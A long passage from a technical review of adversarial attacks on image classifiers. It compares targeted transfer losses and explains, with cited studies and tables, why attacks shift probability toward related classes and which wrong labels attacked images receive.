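The attacker can slow the fading by dividing all the logits by a temperature T above 1 before computing the cross-entropy loss. This makes the probabilities in the loss more even. The network's predictions stay the same because the attacker changes only the loss.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks*, used a temperature for a different reason. Their attack took unusually large steps, which risked jumping out of the region that networks assign to the target, and they softened the probabilities to counter that. Weng and colleagues (2023) applied temperature to the fading gradient itself. The table gives their transfer rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps:

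| Temperature | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 42.7% |
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 5 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 20 | 74.3% |
| 100 | 72.3% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% |

The last two rows are close because, at a very high temperature, all N classes have a softened probability of about 1/N, so the loss lowers every non-target logit by the same small amount. This has the same effect on the probabilities as raising only the target logit, which is what the logit loss does. Raising the temperature therefore moves the loss continuously from cross-entropy toward the logit loss.

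Third classes gain less probability during the attack when the loss uses softened probabilities. At T = 5, the softened probabilities for the clean husky image are 0.45 for husky, 0.27 for malamute, 0.21 for wolf and 0.07 for the bus. The loss pushes malamute down more than half as hard as husky, compared with less than a tenth as hard under ordinary cross-entropy. With free logits and the same push on the target, malamute's initial gain is only about a fifth as large as under ordinary cross-entropy. Changing only the temperature in the loss can therefore make the intermediate probabilities quite different for two targeted attacks on the same image.

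The best temperature varies from network to network. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, T = 5 gave 6.9% transfer, compared with 11.6% for the logit loss. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest, recalculated at every step. Once the target leads, this keeps its probability inside the loss below 73%, so the gradient cannot vanish. That version reached 12.0% on VGG-16. A third variant minimises the angle between the image's features and the target's class vector. Combined with T = 5, it raised transfer to 82.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, but by itself it reached only 0.5% on VGG-16.

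Weng, Luo and Li (2024) also accounted for the spread of the logits in a follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*. They divided the logits by the top logit's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations and scaled by a constant. Transfer from ResNet-50 averaged 37.8% over 16 victim models, against 37.3% for T = 5 and 34.8% for the logit loss. The gain over the logit loss was largest on a surrogate trained to resist attack (60.6% against 55.7%) and negligible on Inception-v3 (9.4% against 9.2%). The simpler remedies had already produced most of the improvement over ordinary cross-entropy.

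### Target rank and results since 2025

The choice of target affects how much the loss matters. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank on the clean image. When the target was the runner-up, attacks transferred in 89.9% of cases with cross-entropy and 83.8% with the logit loss. For the lowest-ranked of 1,000 classes, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. Cross-entropy may do well against the runner-up because the source class is then the main class the target has to overtake, and cross-entropy lowers it directly. But when Weng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test, cross-entropy did worse even for the runner-up, at 77.4% against 83.7%, so its advantage there is uncertain. Both teams found that cross-entropy's success rate falls much faster than the logit loss's as the target's rank drops.

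The ranking of the losses has held up in newer tests. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, compared several of them over 200 steps with random targets. Their victims included Swin, a transformer, whose design differs considerably from that of the surrogates. The table shows average transfer to four victims:

| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 | From VGG-16 | From Inception-v3 |
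|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Logit loss | 38.6% | 24.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Calibrated logits (Weng and colleagues) | 39.9% | 24.4% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Suppressed labels (Zeng and colleagues) | 40.9% | 26.6% | 8.2% | 2.3% |

Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with any of the other three losses makes a large difference on three of the four surrogates. Those three losses are within about 2.5 points of each other on all four surrogates.

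Recent work has gained more by changing parts of the attack other than the loss. *Everywhere Attack* divides the image into 16 blocks and aims for the target class in nine randomly chosen blocks as well as in the whole image. On ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 21.1% to 36.8% with cross-entropy and from 38.6% to 49.7% with the logit loss. A method that mixes in features from other clean images reached 60.9% on its own and 69.8% when combined with *Everywhere Attack*.

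New losses still tend to build on the logit loss. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which attacks classifiers of remote sensing images, adds a penalty to it that keeps the perturbation smooth. The paper gives the same reason for avoiding cross-entropy, which is that the softmax saturates and leaves a very small gradient. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) treats this small gradient and the restoring effect as separate difficulties of targeted attacks that call for different changes to the loss.

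### Rivals that rise against the loss

The logit curves that Weng and colleagues (2023) recorded on ResNet-50 also contradict the free-logit idealisation. If logits could move independently, targeted cross-entropy would lower every logit except the target's. In the real attacks, the two highest non-target logits rose rapidly along with the target's during the first few steps. The classes in those two places may have changed from step to step, but the idealisation would still be wrong, because if every non-target logit fell, the highest of them would fall too.

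The result was even clearer with the logit loss, whose derivative is zero with respect to every logit except the target's. The other leading logits still rose substantially during the attack, so changing the pixels to raise the target's logit must have raised theirs as well.

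## Why related classes gain: shared features

The simplest explanation for why related classes gain in the attacks of Weng and colleagues is that a network computes all its logits from the same features. Related classes, such as husky and malamute, have similar class vectors, so their logits depend on those features in similar ways. An attack has to change the features to reach its target, which moves the logits of related classes together.

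Classes share features because of the design of the last layer, but measurements are needed to show whether related classes have similar class vectors and whether attacks move the features in the expected direction.

### Which logits a feature step raises

If an attack changes the features by Δh, the logit of class j changes by w_j · Δh, because the constant b_j cancels. While the source class still has most of the probability, the Carlini-Wagner margin pushes the features along w_t − w_s, and targeted cross-entropy nearly does. A step of size η in that direction gives

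Δz_j = η w_j · (w_t − w_s) = η (w_j · w_t − w_j · w_s)

The logit of a third class rises if its class vector has a larger dot product with the target's vector than with the source's. An attack from husky to container ship should therefore raise the logit for ocean liner and lower the logit for malamute. If a class resembles both equally, or neither, its logit does not change. The logit loss moves the features only along the target's vector, w_t, which raises the logit of every class that resembles the target. This would explain why other leading logits rose even under a loss that ignores them.

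So classes related to the target gain logit, while classes related to the source lose it. The latter can still gain probability, as an example with two features shows. The source has the class vector (1, 0), the target (0, 1) and a third class (0.707, 0.707). Each logit is 10 times the product of the class vector and the features. The attack moves the features in a straight line from the source's vector to the target's:

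| Share of the path | Source | Third class | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 0.00004 |
| 25% | 0.603 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.101 |
| 75% | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.603 |
| 100% | 0.00004 | 0.051 | 0.949 |

The classifier predicts the third class from 29% to 71% of the way through the attack, even though that class's logit stays at 7.07. Over the whole attack, the source's logit falls from 10 to 0 and the target's rises from 0 to 10, so they cross at 5, well below 7.07. Shared features gave the third class a high logit on the clean image, and all of its later gain in probability comes from softmax normalisation.

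For class vectors of length one, and with no constants, a third class r leads somewhere on such a path exactly when

cos(r, s) + cos(r, t) > 1 + cos(s, t)

This condition is hard to meet. If huskies and container ships have nothing in common, cos(s, t) is zero, and malamute's cosines with the two classes must add up to more than 1. Resemblance to the husky is never enough on its own, because a cosine can't exceed 1.

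Real photographs do not start exactly at the source's class vector, however, and some huskies look a lot like malamutes. For example, a photograph might have logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and −1 for container ship, in a model where the ship's class vector is at right angles to those of both dogs. As the features move along w_t − w_s, the husky and ship logits meet at 2. At that point the malamute logit is 4 if the two dogs' vectors have a cosine of 0, 2.5 if it is 0.5, and 1.6 if it is 0.8. Malamute therefore becomes the top class in the first two cases but not in the third, where its logit falls almost as fast as the husky's. A class similar to the source has a higher logit before the attack but loses more of it as the attack proceeds.

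### Do real attacks follow the class vectors?

An attacker can change only the pixels. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel value. For a given L2 size, the small pixel step that most increases z_t − z_s points along Aᵀ(w_t − w_s), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. That step moves the features by roughly A Aᵀ(w_t − w_s), so the logit changes become

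Δz_j ≈ η w_j · A Aᵀ (w_t − w_s)

This matches the simpler formula only if pixel changes can move every feature equally easily and independently of the others. Otherwise, the earlier layers skew the step towards the features that are easiest to move, and PGD's sign function distorts it further.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how well the simpler formula matches the effect of attacks on the logits. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on four datasets of small images and attacked them with PGD at a limit of 2/255. For each successful attack, they used the last layer's weights to calculate w_j · (w_t − w_s) for every class, and the gradients at the clean image to calculate how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's logit. They then correlated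 the two lists, leaving out the source and target because the attack moves those by design.

In most of the experiments they also placed a narrow layer just before the last one. Fewer features force the class vectors to overlap more, which should strengthen the effect. The table shows the average correlation for three of the datasets, by the number of features per class:

| Dataset | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
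|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The highest correlation comes from a poor classifier. With only two features for ten classes, the CIFAR-10 network labelled 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% with ten features. With five features it reached 87.4%, and the correlation was still 0.59. With one feature per class, the correlation for CIFAR-100 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between third classes. The class vectors partly predict which third classes an attack pushes up, but in the wider networks they leave most of the variation unexplained.

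The overlap does not require a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 384 features and different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions the features effectively occupied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Two networks of the same design can therefore differ greatly in how much an attack on one class affects others.

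Their most direct causal evidence comes from a small artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class. During training, they forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. The same task also showed that related classes don't always have similar vectors. When the inputs of two classes tended to be active together, training pushed their class vectors to right angles, which reduced the interference between them.

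*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) studied overlapping features inside networks. Attacks activated many of these features at once in ordinary networks but not in robust ones, where features overlapped about half as much on average. If class vectors also overlap less in robust networks, classes other than the original and the target should gain less probability during an attack.

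### Changing the labels after the attack

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, computes each logit by measuring how well its encoding of the image matches its encoding of the label's text, instead of using fixed class vectors. An experimenter can therefore attack an image using one list of labels and then classify it with another.

In January 2021 Fort, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, attacked CLIP using CIFAR-10 images, which it classified with 87.37% accuracy without further training. His attacks typically gave the target more than 90% of the probability in under 100 gradient steps. When he then replaced the labels with near-synonyms, CLIP classified an airplane altered to look like a frog as a toad, and cats altered to look like dogs as hounds. The loss did not include the word "toad", so its logit can only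 have risen because its encoding resembles that of "frog".

Attacks transferred much less well to long descriptions, such as one of a four-legged creature that barks, though some still worked. Fort showed examples but did not report success rates. He also replaced the whole list each time, so "toad" had to score higher than "kitty" and "automobile", but never "frog". The test supports the idea that related logits rise together, but does not show how closely.

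### When all class vectors are equally far apart

The strongest case against the argument comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network has fitted every training image. The features of each class converge towards their mean. The class means spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, and each class vector lines up with the mean of its class. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class vectors is −1/(C − 1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

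In this arrangement, husky is as far from malamute as it is from container ship. For every third class, w_j · w_t equals w_j · w_s, so a step along w_t − w_s doesn't change its logit. No third class can have the highest logit on a straight path from source to target. With ten classes and logits scaled by 10 as before, the source and target logits are both 4.4 halfway along the path and every other logit is −1.1, so each third class has a probability of 0.2%. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about ordinary mistakes, finding that full collapse leaves no systematic preference for confusing particular pairs of classes.

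Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked networks in this state. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training data), then ran ten steps of PGD on the training images with a limit of 8/255. The targeted version aimed images of each class at the next class in the list, which kept the classes balanced, and every attack succeeded.

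On average, the attacked features pointed almost exactly in the direction of the target's class mean, rather than ending up in the empty space between classes. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. The attacked features were more spread out than clean ones, and their lengths varied more. Untargeted attacks also caused cluster leaping, which is more surprising because their loss only pushes features away from the correct class. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

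These end points confirm that a finished attack moves the features close to the target's class vector, but they don't rule out a third class gaining along the way. The features move mostly in the later layers. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer and still got about 40% right, while the full network got none right.

Even with equal spacing in the last layer, the untargeted attacks reached some classes far more often than others. If the class vectors are symmetrical, the imbalance must come from somewhere else. A Aᵀ is a good candidate because some feature changes are easier to produce from pixels than others. Relations between classes could remain there after they have disappeared from the last layer.

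Collapse is also largely limited to training images. Su and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that it does not hold on test images, which attack studies normally use. Some networks cannot reach collapse on ImageNet at all, because spacing C classes equally requires at least C − 1 features. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, which has 512 features for 1,000 classes.

### How much similarity remains after training

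Training moves networks only part of the way towards collapse. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) followed networks as they learned ImageNet and found that the networks separated broad groups, such as animals and artifacts, before individual classes. The distances between classes in a ResNet-50's features correlated most strongly with WordNet distances in the middle of training, at about 0.6, and the correlation weakened after that.

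*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2026) compares the class vectors of six networks during training on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. By the end, the average cosine between two class vectors was close to zero, much as in collapse. The closest classes, which are the ones that matter here, were still similar, but they were too few among thousands of pairs to raise the average much. Tables of the cosines showed clear blocks of animals and of artifacts even at epoch 200.

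The networks' ordinary mistakes followed both these similarities and WordNet's. Filus and Żarski ranked all classes by their WordNet similarity to the correct one and scored each mistake from 1 for the nearest class to 0 for the farthest. Late in training, the mistakes averaged about 0.75, whereas random wrong answers would average about 0.5. The mistakes therefore tended toward related classes, but only loosely, since the average one was about a quarter of the way down the ranking.

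Small similarities can also be systematic. In the widest CIFAR-100 networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the average absolute cosine between two class vectors was only 0.06. Yet the pattern of cosines correlated at 0.92 between networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Chance would not produce such similar patterns, so the pattern must come from the images, for instance from features cats and dogs share.

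### Looks, meaning and backgrounds

Related classes can gain probability even if the network doesn't represent meaning, because classes with related names tend to look alike. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) found that ImageNet dog breeds score high on both visual and semantic similarity, so a husky misclassified as a malamute fits either explanation. Pairs that look alike but differ in meaning are more useful for separating the two. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015), an early comparison, found that the two measures gave similar neighbours for Egyptian cat but different ones for soccer ball, which the network placed near football helmet, and very different ones for mushroom and red wine.

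In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) studied eight networks trained on Mini-ImageNet. They connected the classes in a tree by their most similar class vectors, then found the most specific WordNet category containing each connected pair. These categories averaged 7.1 to 7.6 levels below the top of WordNet, compared with about 8.5 for trees built from WordNet itself. For a golden retriever, "animal" is at level 7 and "dog" is at level 14. The connected classes were therefore related in meaning on average, but often only broadly.

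Some links had almost nothing to do with meaning:

| Linked classes | Likely reason, according to Filus and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Coral reef and rock beauty, a reef fish | Often appear in the same photograph |
| Coral reef and bolete, a mushroom | Both grow in clumps of similar shape |
| Robin and stage | Sky in the background; instruments that resemble branches |
| Toucan and green mamba | Green markings and similar surroundings |

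Filus and colleagues inferred these reasons from the images that most and least supported each link. For the reef and the fish, the least supportive images showed a reef from a distance and a fish out of water, which fits the idea that the link depends on the two appearing together.

A shared background is consistent with the shared-feature argument. If sky counts as evidence for both robin and stage, their class vectors become similar, and an attack that strengthens sky-like features raises both logits. Such a background does conflict with the claim that attacks drift towards classes related in meaning. A fair test of that claim would compare third classes whose class vectors are equally similar to the target's but whose WordNet distances from the target differ. If the classes closer in WordNet gained no more probability than the others, similarity in meaning would have no effect beyond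 similarity in appearance.

Experiments on the choice of target offer indirect evidence. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) suggested that similar targets are easier to reach, but found WordNet's tree too simple to capture the similarity that matters. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tested this on three ImageNet networks. They picked the most and least similar target for each class using WordNet, CLIP's text encoder, or one of two models trained only on text, BERT and TinyLLAMA. The table gives the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack for the most similar target, followed by the least similar:

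| Measure of similarity | EfficientNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 30% / 4% | 46% / 24% | 24% / 11% |
| CLIP | 28% / 1% | 47% / 9% | 26% / 1% |
| BERT | 15% / 3% | 32% / 13% | 12% / 3% |
| TinyLLAMA | 11% / 1% | 29% / 11% | 10% / 1% |

Similar targets were easier in every case. One reason is that their boundary with the source class is closer. For class vectors of length one, the distance from the source's vector to its boundary with the target is √((1 − cos(s, t))/2), which is 0.71 for unrelated classes (a cosine of 0) and 0.5 for a cosine of 0.5. PGD succeeded almost every time with either kind of target, so similarity matters mainly when the attack is weak.

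For the most similar targets, CLIP did much better than the two text-only models, which suggests that appearance matters more than how people use the words. WordNet did about as well as CLIP, although it isn't built from images. But much of WordNet's animal hierarchy follows biology, and animals with a recent common ancestor usually look alike, so we can't tell from its success whether appearance matters more.

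### The size of a class's region

A third class might also gain probability because the network assigns it a large region of the space of possible images. Attacks in many directions would then enter that region, whether or not the class resembled the source or the target.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied how much a region's size could matter to an attacker aiming at it. Scale every colour value to lie between 0 and 1, and let V₀ be the smallest share of the image space that any class occupies. Their theorem says that, compared with an untargeted attack, the attacker needs an extra L2 distance of about

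√(ln(1/V₀) / π)

For a class that occupies a thousandth of the space, this distance is 1.48. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, that is a change of about 1 per value on the 0-to-255 scale. For a class that occupies a millionth of the space, the change per value is about 1.4, so making a region a thousand times smaller adds little to the distance.

The theorem assumes that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through the space, but the same paper shows that real images are not. The volume each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With the measured values, the guarantee for untargeted attacks falls below zero, and the targeted theorem relies on the same assumption. The theory therefore does not rule out that region size has a larger effect in real classifiers.

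Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that some targets were much harder to reach than others. They used photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, and measured the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much change as untargeted ones on average, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target. These figures combine many source classes, so resemblance to one particular source cannot explain them. A target could be hard to reach because its region is small or because it resembles none of the other classes, but the team did not measure the regions' sizes.

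If region size were the main cause, the same few third classes should gain in most attacks, whereas if shared features were, the gaining classes should change with the source and target. Both could contribute. A large constant b_j enlarges a class's region and raises its logit on every image, but it cannot make that logit change during an attack. It can still affect which third class has the highest logit when the source's logit falls, and that class gains the most probability from normalisation.

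## Which classes the wrong predictions land in

The final labels of attacked images allow a rough comparison of the effects of region size and shared features, but only if the attacker did not choose those labels. This limits the comparison to untargeted attacks and to targeted images that a network other than the one attacked misclassifies as something other than the target class.

### The clean image's own ranking

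Jung, Akhtar and Hassan, in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* (2021), ran 16 untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, which gave 64,000 attempts. For each attempt they looked up how the attacked network had ranked the final label on the clean image:

| Rank of the final label on the clean image | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 (the attack failed) | 4.7% |
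| 2 (the runner-up) | 52.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% |
| 4 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 6 to 1,000 | 21.6% |

For one photograph of jeans, the classifier's second most likely class was miniskirt, with a probability of 1.02%. A PGD attack raised that probability to 99.34%. Of the 64 attempts on this photograph, the classifier predicted miniskirt after 63 and hoopskirt after the other.

In about 45% of the successful attempts, a class other than the runner-up came first. Its logit must have risen relative to the runner-up's, so the pixel changes moved the logits of the wrong classes by different amounts. Normalisation alone would always put the runner-up first, and so would untargeted cross-entropy if logits could move freely.

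The final label depended more on the network than on the attack. On MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, two versions of one iterative attack gave the same label for 973 of the 1,000 images. Dissimilar attacks matched less often, and one pair on VGG-16 gave the same label for only 274 images. Still, the labels from the 16 attacks on one network usually matched each other more often than the labels from the four networks did under one attack. All 16 attacks follow gradients, so Jung and colleagues could not tell whether other kinds of attack would match as often.

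Ozbulak and colleagues looked at the same ranking for images that mislead a network other than the one attacked. They started from 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks, five convolutional and two vision transformers, all classified correctly. PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on these images produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred. The misled network predicted one of its own top five classes for the clean image 71.1% of the time, and one of its top three 59.6% of the time. Because the correct class ranks first, the top five contains only four wrong classes, and a random wrong label would be one of them 0.4% of the time. The top-five rate was almost the same for both attacks, at 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner.

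The paper also reports 215,717 top-five cases, which would be 74.6% of the total. A count of 205,717 would give 71.1%, so the mismatch probably comes from one wrong digit.

The procedure may have favoured high-ranked classes. Ozbulak and colleagues tested the images on the other networks after every attack step and stopped each attack once it succeeded or reached a limit. Many of the images had therefore probably only just crossed the victim's boundary, and the nearest boundaries tend to belong to classes that already rank high.

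### Staying within a WordNet group

Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how often the wrong label stayed in the same WordNet group as the correct one. The table compares some of their groups with chance, meaning the rate if all 999 wrong classes were equally likely:

| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Chance | In the clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
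| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 80.1% |
| Device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Protective covering | 27 | 12.7% | 2.6% | 75.7% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Canine images stay in their group most often, but that group also has the most classes. Relative to chance, feline images stay in their group about 43 times as often, compared with 6.6 times for canines. Group size also doesn't fully explain the differences in the table, since the device group is nearly as large as the canine group and its images stay in it less than half as often.

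The top-five rate varies much less from group to group. For images of mechanisms, the wrong label almost never stays in the same WordNet group, but nearly two thirds of the time it is one of the top five classes for the clean image. Ranking high on the clean image is therefore a more general pattern than staying in the group. Whether the label stays in the group seems to depend on how alike the group's members look. Birds resemble one another more than protective coverings, which often look quite different.

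Dogs are also overrepresented in the overall figures. Each dog image produced about 21 transferred examples, compared with 15 for the average image and 12 for a bird. This may be because a dog image has many similar classes to be confused with, so a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction to one of them.

Comparing against chance is a weak test, because networks also tend to confuse related classes when there is no attack. A stricter test would compare against how often the same networks confuse, say, two kinds of bird without an attack. That rate cannot be measured on the selected images, because every network classified all of them correctly.

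Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, tested the attacked network itself. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and used three images per class. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD from the clean image, changed ResNet-50's label on every image. The new label stayed in the original group for 59.5% of images, compared with about 10% expected if wrong labels were random. Of the 390 images in the dog group, 336 received another label from that group.

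SemanticAdv, an attack that uses no gradient, gave similar results. It shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture by random amounts until the label changes, for up to 1,000 attempts. It changed the labels of 319 of the 390 dog images to other dog classes, and across all the images, about 54% of its successes gave a label in the same group as the original. No loss function pushed these images towards the runner-up class, so the tendency to land in related classes must come largely from the network and the photographs. But the colour changes were much larger than ordinary adversarial perturbations, and some may have removed colours that the network uses to tell breeds apart.

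### How far the source class falls

When an attack changes the predicted label, the source class may have swapped places with one other class or fallen below hundreds of others. To distinguish these cases, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu used the fooling rate at rank K in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. This is the share of images on which the source class is no longer among the K most probable classes after the attack. At K = 1, it is the ordinary success rate of an untargeted attack.

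They measured distance in meaning with the Wu-Palmer similarity, which uses depth in the WordNet tree:

similarity(i, j) = 2 × depth(a) / (depth(i) + depth(j))

Here a is the most specific category that contains both classes. Two dog breeds at level 16 that share the category "dog" at level 14 score 28/32, or 0.875. A dog breed at level 16 and a vehicle at level 12 that share nothing more specific than a category at level 4 score 8/28, or about 0.29.

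An attack's semantic score is the share of images whose old and new labels have a similarity below 0.7. The visual score is computed the same way, but with the cosine between the two class vectors and a threshold of 0.1. About 95% of class pairs fall below each threshold. An image that keeps its label counts as zero, so an attack scores high only if it often changes labels to dissimilar classes.

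Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. They summarised the fooling rates for K from 1 to 100 as the area under a curve. A larger area means the source class fell further in the ranking. The table gives the range of areas across the four networks. The paper plots the semantic and visual scores as charts, so the last column gives only their approximate order, which is the same for both.

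| Attack | Method | Area | Semantic and visual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Moves to the nearest estimated boundary | 0.02 | Lowest |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimises the perturbation | 0.02 | Lowest |
| FGSM | Takes one large gradient step | 0.19–0.70 | Middle |
| PGD | Takes many small steps | 0.68–0.83 | Middle |
| Least-likely FGSM | Takes many steps towards the lowest-ranked class | 0.43–0.66 | High |
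| UAP | Adds one perturbation to every image | 0.28–0.40 | Highest |
| GD-UAP | Same, but made without any images | 0.29–0.58 | Highest |

DeepFool nearly always swapped the first and second classes, and the source class stayed in the top three on all 10,000 images. PGD pushed the source class down furthest, yet its new labels were closer in meaning to the old ones than the labels produced by the two universal attacks, UAP and GD-UAP. So an attack can remove most of the evidence for the source class and still end at a related class. On GoogLeNet, PGD's wrong predictions for dog photographs were mostly other breeds.

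The Carlini-Wagner scores depend on the attack's settings. With a higher learning rate, the attack pushed the source class down further and scored higher on both measures of distance, but rates above 0.1 also visibly distorted the images.

The DeepFool result differs somewhat from that of Shamsabadi and colleagues. In their tests, DeepFool's success rate fell from 98% at K = 1 to 35% at K = 5, so it pushed the source class out of the top five on about a third of images. Their 3,000 images included some that the network had misclassified before the attack, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, in both papers DeepFool often leaves the source class near the top.

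A high visual score can accompany a low semantic one. Of the four networks, ResNet-152 had the lowest semantic scores and the highest visual ones. DeepFool also caused some confusions between classes that are far apart in WordNet, such as brain coral and jackfruit (Wu-Palmer similarity 0.46). These two have similar surface patterns, and the new label was already the second most probable class on the clean image. Another confusion was between eggnog and mixing bowl, probably because photographs of eggnog usually contain a bowl.

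### Paired errors on CIFAR-10

Training a network to resist attack does not remove these patterns. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack's loss compared the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival, rescaled so that the overall size of the logits had no effect.

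For each network they made a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often images of each class receive each label. In the average of these matrices, most errors fell into a few pairs, and they usually went in both directions:

| Pair | Possible connection |
|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Similar meaning and appearance |
| Car and truck | Similar meaning and appearance |
| Plane and ship | Similar backgrounds; both are vehicles |
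| Deer and frog | Similar backgrounds |
| Deer and bird | Similar backgrounds |

The deer pairs are the most useful for separating meaning from appearance. Horse is the closest relative of deer among the ten classes, since both are hoofed mammals, but the attacks mostly changed deer predictions to frog or bird. Schwinn and colleagues suggest shared backgrounds as the reason, though they did not test this by changing the backgrounds. Their explanation would fit the background effects that Filus and colleagues found in class vectors.

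The networks were also vulnerable on many of the same images. Two of the 19 had almost no resistance to strong attacks, but the other 17 all classified the same 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack and all misclassified another 2,471. The misclassified images were mostly birds, cats, deer and dogs, while planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks were more common among the correctly classified ones. On some images, every network gave the same wrong label. For example, all the networks classified a golf cart and an ambulance, both labelled as cars in the dataset, as trucks when attacked.

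Part of this concentration comes from the attack rather than the network. Schwinn and colleagues designed the Jitter loss, which adds random noise to the rescaled softmax outputs at each step so that the attack explores more directions. On one of the networks, attacks with Jitter produced many more combinations of source class and wrong label than attacks with the margin loss, and reduced accuracy from 51.29% to 47.85%. The network was therefore open to many confusions that the original attack had not found.

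### A few labels for every image

Universal perturbations, single patterns added to every photograph, produce a very different distribution of labels. UAP computes such a pattern by adding up DeepFool perturbations from many images while keeping the total within the size limit. When Mopuri and colleagues added a universal perturbation to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17% of the 1,000 classes. They call the most frequent of these classes "dominant labels". Attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image did not concentrate predictions in this way.

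One hypothesis is that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. Another explanation is the shared-feature account. If the same pattern changes the features of every image by roughly the same Δh, then w_j · Δh is largest for the same few classes each time. Those classes would gain on every image even if their regions were no larger than average.

A more recent attack gives some evidence for the second explanation. In *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026), the attacker trains a small image filter with a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 grid of weights per colour channel. The filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels around each point, and the attack adds the result to the photograph. The perturbation therefore varies with the photograph, but the filter stays the same, and the attack needs no gradient once the filter is trained.

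Warnecke and Rieck trained 5 by 5 filters on 1,000 images to mislead ResNet-50, at two strengths. The weaker filter changed colour values by about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (root mean square). When it succeeded, ResNet-50 classified 39.1% of the images as "window screen" and no more than 1.6% as any other class. An even spread would put 0.1% in each class. The stronger filter changed colour values by about 25. When it succeeded, the most common classes were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%), followed by "dung beetle", "pinwheel" and "paddle" (2.5% to 3% each).

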